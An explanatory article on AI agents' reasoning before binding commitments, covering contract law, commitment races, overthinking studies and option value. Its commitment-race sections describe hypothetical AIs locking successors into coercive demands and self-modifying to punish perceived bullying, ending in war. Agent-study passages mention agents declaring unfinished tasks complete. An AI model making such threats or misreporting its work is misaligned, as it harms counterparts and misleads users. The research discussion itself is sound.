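# Time pressure, thinking budgets and how much AI agents deliberate before making binding commitments

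## Commitment, deliberation and the cost of thinking time

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking its own actions, such as sending messages, running software, filling in forms and making payments. People now use agents to shop, negotiate and sign on their behalf. An agent can easily undo most of its actions, but it cannot freely take back a signature or a payment once someone else relies on it. How much the agent reasons before such a step depends on its training, the product's settings and how long the other side will wait, all of which currently tend to favor less reasoning.

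Purchasing by AI agents has grown quickly. In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, describes "a bit of a turning point", which he attributes to mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets these agents pay retailers and government services, including for parking tickets. In one promotional video, a granola bar maker gives her agent $400, which it uses to build and run an advertising campaign, buying images, music and a script. A customer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved the budget but not every choice within it, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). Yet retailers such as Target already treat the agent's choices as the customer's own.

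### What makes a commitment binding

A binding commitment is an act that removes or penalises an agent's later options in a way other parties can rely on. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks how the buyer of a house that is worth $20,000 to him could hold the price at $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He could still pay $16,001, but that would now cost him $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows of the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic depends on the seller seeing the bet and believing it, and it fails if the seller can pay the third party to call the bet off.

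An agent that buys parts for a factory might draft an offer for 500 pumps at $90 each. While the draft stays in the agent's own workspace, nobody can rely on it, and the agent can rewrite or delete it freely. Under the United Nations convention on the international sale of goods, whose text Unilex publishes, the message becomes an effective offer when it reaches the seller, provided it is definite about the goods, quantity and price and shows an intention to be bound. The buyer can still revoke the offer until the seller has dispatched an acceptance, unless the offer indicates that it is irrevocable, for instance by fixing a time for acceptance, or the seller has reasonably relied on it as irrevocable. Once the acceptance reaches the buyer, a contract exists and backing out is a breach.

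The same convention lets a party withdraw an acceptance if the withdrawal arrives no later than the acceptance does. A merchant who had posted a letter could use that rule to think again and send a telegram. Between agents that exchange messages in a fraction of a second the window is gone in practice, and any second thoughts have to come before the agent sends. Pre-commitment reasoning means just that: the reasoning an agent does before it makes a binding commitment. (Game theorists use "precommitment" for something else, the tying of one's own hands in advance.)

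The law does not generally require a person to review a deal before an agent commits to it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, that state's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Forty-nine states have adopted the act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that purchasing agents can probably bind their users under it. A sizeable exception is that individuals may escape a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislatures from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system, and a surprising outcome is not enough on its own to undo the attribution.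 An optional article would protect users who could not reasonably have expected the action, if the other side knew or should have known that they did not expect it. None of these rules depends on how long the agent reasoned, so a quick acceptance is as binding as a carefully considered one.

An agent can also bind itself without a contract. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a subagent, a second AI process, to handle the negotiation, instructs it never to pay more than $90 a pump, and then gives up the power to change that instruction. If the seller can verify the instruction and that it can't be changed, the seller knows the subagent cannot go above $90. If the purchasing agent can still change the instruction, or the seller can't check it, the purchasing agent has only delegated the negotiation. Schelling described the human version, a bargaining agent whose instructions are visible to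 the other side and hard or impossible to change. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives "subagents that are bound to auditable instructions" as an example of how AIs might make credible commitments.

### Commitment races

If binding oneself brings an advantage, both sides can pursue it. Schelling imagines a culture in which "cross my heart" is absolutely binding. Whoever first names a price and adds those words wins, since the other party can only accept or refuse. He then has the two sides bargain by letter. A vow takes effect when its writer signs, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both may sign before either letter is delivered. Each party has then bound itself to a price the other cannot accept, and there is no sale.

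*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before the others, so all commit earlier than is good for them. The argument concerns agents that judge only by consequences. Such an agent will make a threat whenever it expects the victim to give way. It will also give way to a credible threat, because yielding is the best option left once the threat is fixed, and it gives no weight to how the threat came about. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first sets the terms. Kokotajlo illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve.

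In a game of chicken, throwing out your steering wheel works only if the other driver sees you do it. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, without knowing that the other is doing so, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a slower version, in which two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their formulas for a fair share differ slightly, so a demand that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other, and when they meet years later they are locked into war.

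Kokotajlo adds that being "first" depends on the order in which agents learn about one another, not strictly on clock time. An agent that keeps thinking may work out what its counterpart has committed to, or is about to commit to, and from then on it will adapt to that commitment instead of making its own. An agent in the race therefore has two reasons to keep its deliberation short, because thinking takes time and can also reveal facts that weaken the agent's position. Agents also have the ordinary motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but Kokotajlo claims that the motive to commit early leads them to commit well before the point that would be best for everyone.

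This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and Kokotajlo labelled its claims as strong, but vaguely stated and weakly held. The argument also depends on the second party giving way. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one has committed to taking $6 or leaving both with nothing. If the other accepts with a probability just under five in six, the demand earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. An agent known to respond this way removes the reward for committing first, but about one in six of these deals fails. Whether the agents companies build will behave this way is an open question.

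DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda gives a simple example of a commitment race going wrong. Two AIs compete for a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. If both commit before either can see what the other has done, their demands add up to 120% of the resource.

An example with invented payoffs shows why a sensible agent might take the risk. In this example, a clash leaves both agents with nothing. An agent that sees in time that the other has locked in settles for the remaining 40. If both hold off, they split the resource evenly.

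| | B locks in 60% | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60%** | 0 each | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| **A waits** | A gets 40, B gets 60 | 50 each |

Let *q* be the probability that B locks during the delay. On average, locking is worth 60(1 − *q*) to A and waiting is worth 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*), so locking is better for A whenever *q* is below 0.2. The same is true for B, so if each AI thinks the other is less than 20% likely to lock, both lock. In the balanced case, where each locks with a probability of 20%, they clash one time in 25 and each averages 48, less than the 50 each would get if neither could lock. If clashes did more harm, each AI would lock less often.

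DiGiovanni doubts that it is enough to make the demand revocable, so that an AI insists on 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. The AI may reason that a counterpart who knows the demand will soften has an incentive to demand more, and so keep its own demand unconditional. In the agenda, the preferred remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two AIs could keep their demands but agree that, if the demands clash, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A crude commitment made in haste can prevent such an improvement.

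### Why thinking takes time

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and every token requires another round of computation. Developers train a reasoning model to write out working before it answers or acts. The pieces of text in that working are thinking tokens. An agent might spend them on adding up a bill, checking a clause against its user's instructions or trying out a counteroffer before making it. Each token depends on those before it, so the model cannot write them all at once, and the time grows with the length:

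thinking time = thinking tokens ÷ tokens per second

At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, 2,000 thinking tokens take 20 seconds, so ten negotiation turns with that much thinking would add up to 200 seconds of thinking. A counterpart that runs at the same speed but uses only 200 thinking tokens a turn would think for two seconds each time.

Large current models are slower than the round figure. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 69. At those speeds, the 20 seconds would become 37 for Astra and 29 for Fable. The wait that a user or counterpart notices is latency, the time between a request and the agent's response or action. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that on its maximum setting the model takes 214.4 seconds, including thinking,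 to produce the first token of its answer. The median for models at similar prices is 16.13 seconds. On its low setting, Astra begins to answer after 2.46 seconds. At 54 tokens a second, it could generate about 11,600 tokens of thought during the wait on the maximum setting and about 130 on the low one.

Thinking also costs money. GPT-6 Astra's output price is $50 per million tokens, so 2,000 thinking tokens cost 10 cents. That is trivial beside an order for 500 pumps, but it matters more in the market for tiny payments that Roberts foresees. If agents there haggle over whether a piece of data should cost 50 cents or 75, 5,000 thinking tokens would cost as much as the 25-cent difference.

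### Pressure to think less, and the case for exceptions

In training, developers can apply a length penalty, which reduces the reward for a correct answer when the model uses more tokens to reach it. In products, a thinking budget caps the thinking tokens for one response, and an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, changes how much the model tends to think. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that output tokens varied elevenfold across the five effort settings of Claude Fable 5.1. The environment also imposes deadlines, such as when an auction closes, an offer expires or an impatient seller turns to another buyer.

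These pressures are often useful because they limit overthinking, which is reasoning that takes more time and money without improving the result, or that makes it worse. Spending three minutes thinking about a parking ticket is an example. But unless someone changes an agent's effort setting partway, the same setting applies when it drafts an offer and when it accepts one. With adaptive thinking, the model decides how long to think at each turn, so it could think longer before accepting an offer if it has learned to recognise which of its actions are binding.

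Exempting some commitments from the pressure to think less would need a deliberation floor, a minimum of reasoning, checking or waiting that an agent may not skip before a given kind of commitment. The Legal Context Protocol, the open standard that PYMNTS describes, already does something close to this in commerce by halting high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

The argument for setting a minimum on the agent's own reasoning assumes that more thought leads to better commitments, but there is little direct evidence for this. Researchers have mostly compared long and short reasoning on mathematics, coding and games, so conclusions about contracts are usually inferred from those results. An agent may also complete the required thinking step without it affecting the decision. In a commitment race, an agent that must think for 20 seconds gives its counterpart 20 seconds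 to commit first, unless the minimum applies to both.

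## The view that agents should think less

The case for giving agents less time to think comes from research on mathematics, programming and web browsing. Its supporters say that models write a lot of unnecessary reasoning, which sometimes leads them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. They add that an agent usually learns more by taking a step and seeing the result than by trying to predict it. Someone who accepted these arguments would cut thinking budgets almost everywhere, perhaps even on the turn when an agent makes a binding commitment.

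### Reasoning that continues past the answer

Reasoning models often reach the right answer long before they stop. *DyCon* (2026), a study of how to control reasoning length, used a language model to find the first step at which the correct answer appeared in other models' reasoning. The median was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and 43% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The point varied so much between problems that no single cut-off would suit them all. The remaining steps typically make up more than half of the reasoning, though not all of them are wasted, since the model has no answer key and may be using them to check its work.

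The extra steps take time. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, built an agent in which one small model decided whether to use tools and a second model wrote the final answer, and they tested different models in the second role. On 500 mathematics problems, Phi-4-reasoning got 92.4% right and averaged 181 seconds per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B got 87.6% right and averaged 70 seconds. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require looking things up and combining several tools, Phi-4-reasoning took 2.7 times as long as Qwen3.5-4B and scored slightly lower, at 11.5% against 12.1%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of longer thinking, because the models differ in other ways. Phi-4-reasoning also reached the 4,096-token limit on all but one of the GAIA tasks.

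Mia and Amini's results also show agents reasoning too little. They had GPT-4.1 judge whether each run contained too much reasoning, too little or about the right amount. Every run it judged to have too little ended in a wrong or incomplete answer. These made up between 37% and 72% of runs on GAIA, depending on the model.

### Planning instead of acting

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, applied the argument to agents. They gave 19 language models real bug reports from software projects, along with tools for reading files, editing code and running tests. An agent with these tools can run a test and read the error, or it can reason about what the test would probably show. Cuadron and colleagues say an agent is overthinking when it relies too heavily on such reasoning and fails to get feedback it needs. A long chain of reasoning does not count as overthinking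 by itself.

They analysed 4,018 trajectories, the logs of what an agent did on a task (the paper's results section counts 3,908), and describe three patterns:

- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent writes more and more elaborate plans but makes little progress on the code.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues several steps at once, each depending on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
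- **Premature disengagement:** the agent gives up, or declares the job finished, because of what it predicts would happen.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each trajectory and scored it for overthinking from 0 to 10, without seeing whether the fix had worked. On a sample of 20, its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, and among reasoning models each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. This correlation does not establish that overthinking caused the failures. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models may fall back on internal reasoning after their actions have repeatedly failed.

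Their cost comparison used o1, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that is far weaker than current models. They ran it at two effort settings, then tried making several cheap attempts at each bug and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score.

| Setting | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| High effort, one attempt | 29.1% | $1,400 |
| Low effort, one attempt | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, best-scoring of two | 27.3% | $800 |
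| Low effort, best-scoring of three | 30.3% | $1,200 |

The low-effort runs had higher overthinking scores than the high-effort runs, averaging 2.77 against 2.43, so these results don't show that less thinking is better. (The paper gives the difference as 35%, but these averages differ by 14%.) With fewer reasoning tokens, o1 made less use of feedback and fixed fewer bugs per attempt. The low-effort setting became competitive only because the agent could try again. Changing how o1 called its tools made a bigger difference than the effort setting or the extra attempts. With native function calling, the high-effort version fixed 47.7% of bugs and its overthinking score fell to 1.05, although Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement.

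Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, compared thinking and acting more directly. Their agent, which ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B, attempted 62 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. They used extra computation in three ways: making the agent think again before each action, sampling several possible actions and taking a vote, and asking the agent to reconsider after it declared the task finished and carry on if necessary. The last method raised the success rate from about 23% to at least 28%, while the other two gained less than 3 percentage points for a similar amount of computation.

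Shen and colleagues explain this by saying that each new step brings new information, whereas longer thinking "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has". An agent booking a hotel can reason at length about one listing and still miss a better one it never opened. *EdgeBench* (2026) extends this line of work to 134 test environments and measures how agents' best results improve over time as they act, receive feedback and revise.

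Thinking can keep an agent from using a tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports cases in which a coordinating agent did worse with thinking switched on. In one, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the version without thinking ran code and got it right. In another, the agent concluded without searching that it couldn't access an online document, and answered with a disclaimer.

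Still, *Thinking vs. Doing* is weak support for skipping deliberation. The agent succeeded on only 14.8% of tasks with no written reasoning, compared with 23.8% when it reasoned briefly before each action. Pausing before the final step worked best. During one such pause, the agent noticed that it had found the right address in an address book but had not made the change the task required. However, too many rounds of checking sometimes led it to replace right answers with wrong ones.

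### How long is long enough?

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where longer reasoning stops helping. The researchers made two models reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens, adding "Wait" when a model would have stopped early and cutting it off at the limit. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On a second set of problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens for the easiest and about 8,000 for the hardest.

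On one counting problem, the model reached the correct answer, 220, then rechecked the boundary cases and changed it to 198. *When More Thinking Hurts* also reports that, beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The paper's counts of these changes do not fit its accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens onwards, 43 answers change from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, which should lower accuracy, yet accuracy rises from 53.8% to 54.9%. If the accuracy figures are right, thinking past the peak lowered the stronger model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

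Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found a similar peak with a different method. They trained many versions of three small models, using length penalties of different strengths, and compared each version's reasoning length with its accuracy. In many cases, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a penalty got 19.5% right with more than 12,000.

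They also looked at the answer each version gave most often when it attempted the same problem many times. This most common answer kept improving as reasoning grew longer, even where the average attempt got worse. To see how both can happen, suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. With medium-length reasoning, it gets the first right all ten times and the second right four times, giving the same wrong answer on the other six. Its average is 70%, but its most common answer is right on only one of the two problems. With longer reasoning, it gets the first right seven times and the second six times. The average falls to 65%, but the most common answer is now right on both. An agent that acts on its first answer would therefore be less accurate on average with longer reasoning. To benefit from it, the agent would have to attempt the problem several times and act on its most common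 answer, which takes several times as much computation.

### Verbose and harmful overthinking

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish overthinking that is only wasteful from overthinking that ruins an answer. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and make it answer there, which shows the first step at which it would have been right. They call the reasoning after that step verbose if the model's final answer is also right, and harmful if it is wrong.

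By this measure, harmful overthinking is common. The models they tested on questions about images reached a right answer and then abandoned it on about 10% of questions. Qwen3, working with text alone, did so on a third of AIME 2025 problems. It scored 58.3%, but would have scored 91.7% if it had always stopped at its first right answer. No real system could do that, since it would need to know the answer in advance.

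A simple remedy would be to stop the reasoning once the model seems to have settled on an answer. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping when the answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row, and then for two.

| Rule | Average steps | Accuracy | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Stop after five unchanged answers | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
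| Stop after two unchanged answers | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

Both rules removed a lot of verbose reasoning, but harmful overthinking became more common, probably because a model that abandons a right answer often returns to it, and stopping early can cut it off before it does. Shorter reasoning does not always have this effect. DualMind-VLM, a model trained to choose when to reason, used half as many steps as a comparable model trained to think more. It also had a lower rate of harmful overthinking (8.6% against 11.1%) and almost the same accuracy.

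### Is the harm real?

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) argue in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that much of the apparent harm comes from how researchers average their results. Many graphs of accuracy against reasoning length include, at each length, only the chains of reasoning that are still running. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early with the right answer, so those that remain are increasingly on hard problems.

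In the paper's example, four chains are still running at 2,000 tokens, and three would give the right answer if they stopped there, so accuracy is 75%. Two of those three then finish and leave the average. At 2,500 tokens, one chain with a right answer and one with a wrong answer are still running, so accuracy is 50%. The graph shows a 25-point drop even though no chain has changed its answer.

Zhou, Rong and Lin followed the same chains from one length to the next to measure how much of the decline in real graphs comes from the loss of finished chains. For one model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that continued improved by 20.0 points, but the loss of chains that had finished, most of them correct, lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. They tested six models, and wherever the graph fell, this loss was the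 reason.

The criticism does not apply equally to all the earlier work. *When More Thinking Hurts* kept every problem in its main graph by forcing the models to continue, so the small drop after 12,000 tokens was not caused by problems leaving the average. The study also checked 312 answers that ran long without forcing, and the decline there could well come from harder problems taking longer. Nohara and colleagues compared models on whole sets of problems, so the criticism does not apply to the peak they found either.

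Zhou, Rong and Lin also measured the harm directly. At any point in a chain, the model has a "stop-now answer", the one it would give if it stopped there. They compare the chance that this answer is right, which they call "commitment" (unrelated to binding commitments), with the chance that the final answer will be right. Both chances matter in deciding whether to stop. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending up right, but the stop-now answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and 25% in the second. The first chain should stop and the second should go on.

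The researchers picked 379 moments in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on mathematics problems when it would have answered correctly if stopped. They chose these moments without looking at how the reasoning had ended, then let the model continue four separate times from each one. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 moments, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

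The gap between this result and the losses of a third that Caldarella and colleagues found on AIME partly reflects how often each study checked for a right answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin checked every 512 tokens, while Caldarella and colleagues checked after every step, which gave a passing guess many more chances to count as a right answer that the model later lost. Guessing cannot explain the whole gap, because it should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where Caldarella and colleagues found less harmful overthinking than on open-ended ones. The problems also differ in difficulty. When Zhou, Rong and Lin tried AIME, only 12 of their 120 chains had a right answer early enough to lose. None of them lost it, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 25%.

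If longer reasoning rarely ruins an answer, stopping early cannot improve accuracy by much. Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated that always stopping at the best moment, which again requires knowing the answer, would raise accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion one, with 39% fewer tokens. None of the 44 realistic stopping rules they could test on the smaller model improved accuracy while saving tokens.

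Saving tokens can be worth some loss of accuracy, and the paper's formula allows for this:

value of continuing = chance that the final answer is right − chance that the stop-now answer is right − price of the extra tokens

Weighing the price of more thinking against a higher chance of being right requires putting both in the same units, so the decision depends on how much a right answer is worth. Suppose that 2,000 more tokens cost 10 cents and raise the chance of being right from 80% to 86%. If a right answer is worth $1 more than a wrong one, the improvement is worth 6 cents and the model should stop. If it is worth $100 more, the improvement is worth $6 and the model should continue.

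All these measurements come from mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters. An appendix extends the formula to agents that use tools and to groups of agents, but without any experiments.

### What carries over to binding commitments

These studies are hard to apply to contracts mainly because a software agent can usually retry after feedback. If its fix fails a test, it can read the error and write another. *EdgeBench* counts an agent's best result so far, so a failed attempt only uses up time. The cheap strategy for o1 also depended on making two or three complete attempts at each bug. An agent that has signed a contract for 500 pumps often cannot retry. If it accepts two sellers' offers in order to compare them, it has bought 1,000 pumps. It could draft two acceptances and compare them before sending either, but that would be more deliberation before the commitment.

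"Learn by acting" therefore needs some adjustment when actions are hard to undo. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in company software, where an agent cannot try a plan that deletes a record and then try another that needs it. The system lets the agent look things up without changing anything and uses what it finds to predict the result of each action. With GPT-5.4 making the predictions, the success rate on airline customer-service tasks rose from 60% with one candidate plan to 82% with 16 to choose from. A purchasing agent could likewise check stock levels, delivery terms and its user's instructions before it accepts an offer. But it cannot look up how a seller would respond to a lower offer. It has to make the offer to find out, and that offer may itself be binding.

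The formula for the value of continuing still applies to signing a contract, but high stakes make the price of tokens almost irrelevant. That does not mean that more thinking will help. Suppose a bad clause in the pump contract would cost the buyer $4,500. If another 2,000 tokens of thinking made the agent one percentage point more likely to decide correctly, they would be worth $45, against 10 cents for the tokens plus any cost of the delay. But if the agent already had the right decision, and further thinking made it 3.6 percentage points less likely to keep it, the expected loss would be $162.

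*Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent's reasoning matters most at the start and end of a purchase. Ning and colleagues ran an agent through 200 tasks in a simulated web shop and removed its reasoning at one turn at a time. Removing it in the middle of a task saved tokens and improved accuracy. Removing it at the first turn, when the agent makes its plan, or in the final turns, when it is usually about to buy, made the results worse. They attribute the damage in the final turns to lost context, which the agent had to use extra tokens to recover. The agent ran on a single 8-billion-parameter model, and its purchases involved no real money.

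## The view that binding commitments need protected deliberation

An agent that cannot retry has more reason to think before it acts. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, give two reasons to worry about hasty commitments. The agent may not yet have thought of a possibility that would change its mind, and the commitment may permanently rule out a better arrangement. The researchers are concerned with AIs that bargain over much higher stakes, but economists have long recognized that it can be worth delaying an irreversible choice, and this applies to ordinary contracts too.

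### Keeping an option open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. Building destroys the wild land permanently, while waiting leaves the owner free to build later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this difference counts against building now, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974) showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

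Suppose a factory's agent can order pumps today. The order will gain $10,000 if a certain customer renews its contract and lose $8,000 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Ordering today gains $1,000 on average. But if the customer will decide within a week and the seller will hold the price, the agent can wait and order only if the customer renews. Waiting gains $5,000 on average, so the option to wait is worth $4,000. If the agent could cancel for free, waiting would add nothing, because the agent could order today and cancel if the customer didn't renew, which would also gain $5,000 on average.

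Waiting helps here because news arrives. An agent that thinks for 20 seconds may receive no news at all, and can only work out more of what its existing information implies. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, showed how to put a value on that. They treated a computation as an action with its own costs and benefits:

value of computation = expected value of the action chosen after thinking − expected value of the action the agent would choose now − cost of the delay

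By this measure, thinking that could not change the agent's choice is worthless. The agent can't know exactly what a line of thought is worth without pursuing it, so it has to estimate, for instance from how much similar thinking has helped before.

### When deliberation is worth the delay

An example with invented numbers shows how deliberating can leave an agent better or worse off. A commitment has a flaw with probability *p*. The agent gains 10 if the commitment is sound and loses 100 if it is flawed. Deliberation catches 70% of flaws, and the agent then declines the deal and gets 0. But the delay loses the deal 20% of the time, which also leaves the agent with 0.

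commit now = 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

deliberate first = 0.8 × [10(1 − *p*) − 0.3 × 100*p*] = 8 − 32*p*

The 0.8 is the chance that the deal survives the delay, and the 0.3 is the share of flaws that deliberation misses. The two options break even when 78*p* = 2, which means the chance of a flaw is about 2.6%.

| Chance of a flaw | Commit now | Deliberate first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 7.68 |
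| 2% | 7.8 | 7.36 |
| 2.6% | about 7.2 | about 7.2 |
| 10% | −1 | 4.8 |
| 25% | −17.5 | 0 |

With a 2% chance of a flaw, committing immediately is better, because deliberating loses a fifth of the good deals to avoid a rare loss. With a 10% chance, deliberating is better. The agent could also refuse the deal and get 0, which beats committing immediately once the chance of a flaw passes 9.1%. At 10%, refusing is therefore the best quick decision, and deliberating is worth 4.8 more. Between 9.1% and 25%, the deal is worth pursuing only if the agent deliberates first.

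The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. It would fall to about 0.26% if a flaw cost 1,000 instead of 100, rise to 5.6% if the delay lost half of all deals, and rise to 6.7% if deliberation caught only 10% of flaws. The example also assumes that the agent never rejects a sound deal after deliberating, but reasoning models sometimes abandon right answers on mathematics problems. If deliberation led the agent to reject 5% of sound deals, the break-even point would be 3.1%.

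The 70% is the hardest of these numbers to replace with a real one. A business could look up how often its deals go wrong and how often sellers walk away, but it would have to run the same agent on the same contracts with and without the extra minute of thinking to learn how many flaws that minute catches.

### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

An agent can do this calculation correctly and still go wrong if it has overlooked a whole kind of flaw. An agent buying pumps might compare prices, delivery dates and warranties but never check whether the pumps run on the factory's voltage. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call this unawareness, which differs from ordinary uncertainty because the agent has assigned no probability to the possibility. They argue that unawareness is more likely the earlier an agent commits, and that a commitment race could push early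 AIs to commit before they have thought of everything relevant.

Their example is a version of Chicken in which the other driver perfectly predicts what Alice will do. Alice scores 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. If she plans to swerve whenever he drives straight, he will foresee that and drive straight. So she commits to driving straight whatever he does. He foresees this and swerves, and she scores 0.

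Alice has not considered that the other driver might be "crazy", meaning that he drives straight whatever she plans. If the chance of this is *p*, driving straight is worth −10*p* to her on average. A plan to swerve whenever he drives straight is worth −1, since she would then swerve for either kind of driver. If *p* is more than 10%, she should have planned to swerve.

Suppose the other driver keeps going, and Alice only then realises that he might be crazy. Her original plan was updateless, meaning that she chose it for how well she expected it to do at the outset and meant to keep to it whatever she observed. Macé and colleagues compare a closed-minded agent, which ignores the new thought and drives on, with an open-minded agent, which asks what probability it should have given the possibility at the start and switches to the plan that would have been best under that probability. If an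 open-minded Alice decides that she should have put the chance at one in two, driving straight was worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

Others can exploit an open-minded agent. A normal driver who knows that Alice will reconsider can drive straight on purpose, which makes her think he might be crazy and give way. She then scores −1, where a closed-minded agent would have scored 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general no rule can both follow the plan that looks best after the discovery and rule out this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

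Alice can act on her new thought only because she still has her steering wheel. An agent that has signed for 500 pumps and then thinks of the voltage has to pay to get out of the contract. An agent making a binding commitment therefore needs to have the thought before it signs, or to sign a contract that lets it withdraw. Macé and colleagues do not say how long an agent should think first, and their example does not show how much extra thinking would help. Alice discovers the crazy driver by seeing him keep going, and thinking longer beforehand might or might not have brought him to mind.

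Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that an agent knows about flaws that affect 2% of deals but is unaware of another kind that affects 3%. It estimates that committing now is worth 7.8 and thinking first is worth 7.36, so committing now looks better. But committing now is actually worth only 4.5. If deliberation would catch 70% of both kinds of flaw, thinking first is worth 6.4, and the agent loses 1.9 by hurrying. If deliberation would catch 70% of the familiar flaws but none of the unfamiliar ones, thinking first is worth 4.72, and the agent loses only 0.22.

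### How a hasty commitment rules out a better bargain

A commitment can be sound when the agent makes it and still prevent a better outcome. DiGiovanni is mainly concerned with commitments that rule out a safe Pareto improvement, such as an agreement to settle a conflict by simulated war.

The two AIs that each demand 60% of a resource would rather fight than back down. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a war would destroy half of it, and each side is equally likely to win what remains. War is then worth 25 to each on average. If they agree beforehand to simulate the war and give the winner the whole resource, a clash is worth 50 to each on average. They only need to agree on a less destructive way to settle the matter if bargaining fails, not on a fair split, which is often what rivals find hardest.

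If one AI has already locked its successor into an instruction to demand 60% and go to war if the other side refuses, the successor cannot accept the simulated war, even though both sides would prefer it. A more careful instruction would have added "unless the other side has bound itself to honour the result of a simulation". This exception would not weaken the demand, but somebody has to think of it before the instruction becomes permanent.

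Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give a numerical example, again based on Chicken, in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The two players secretly write down "dare" or "swerve" and then reveal their choices. Beforehand, they bind themselves to actions and payments that depend on what they write. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

| Choices | Ordinary game | With the agreement |
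|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff under the agreement is halfway between the old payoff and 5. This keeps the relative merits of the choices the same, so each player should choose as in the ordinary game. Nobody does worse in any of the four outcomes. Both players can therefore accept the agreement even if each expects to win.

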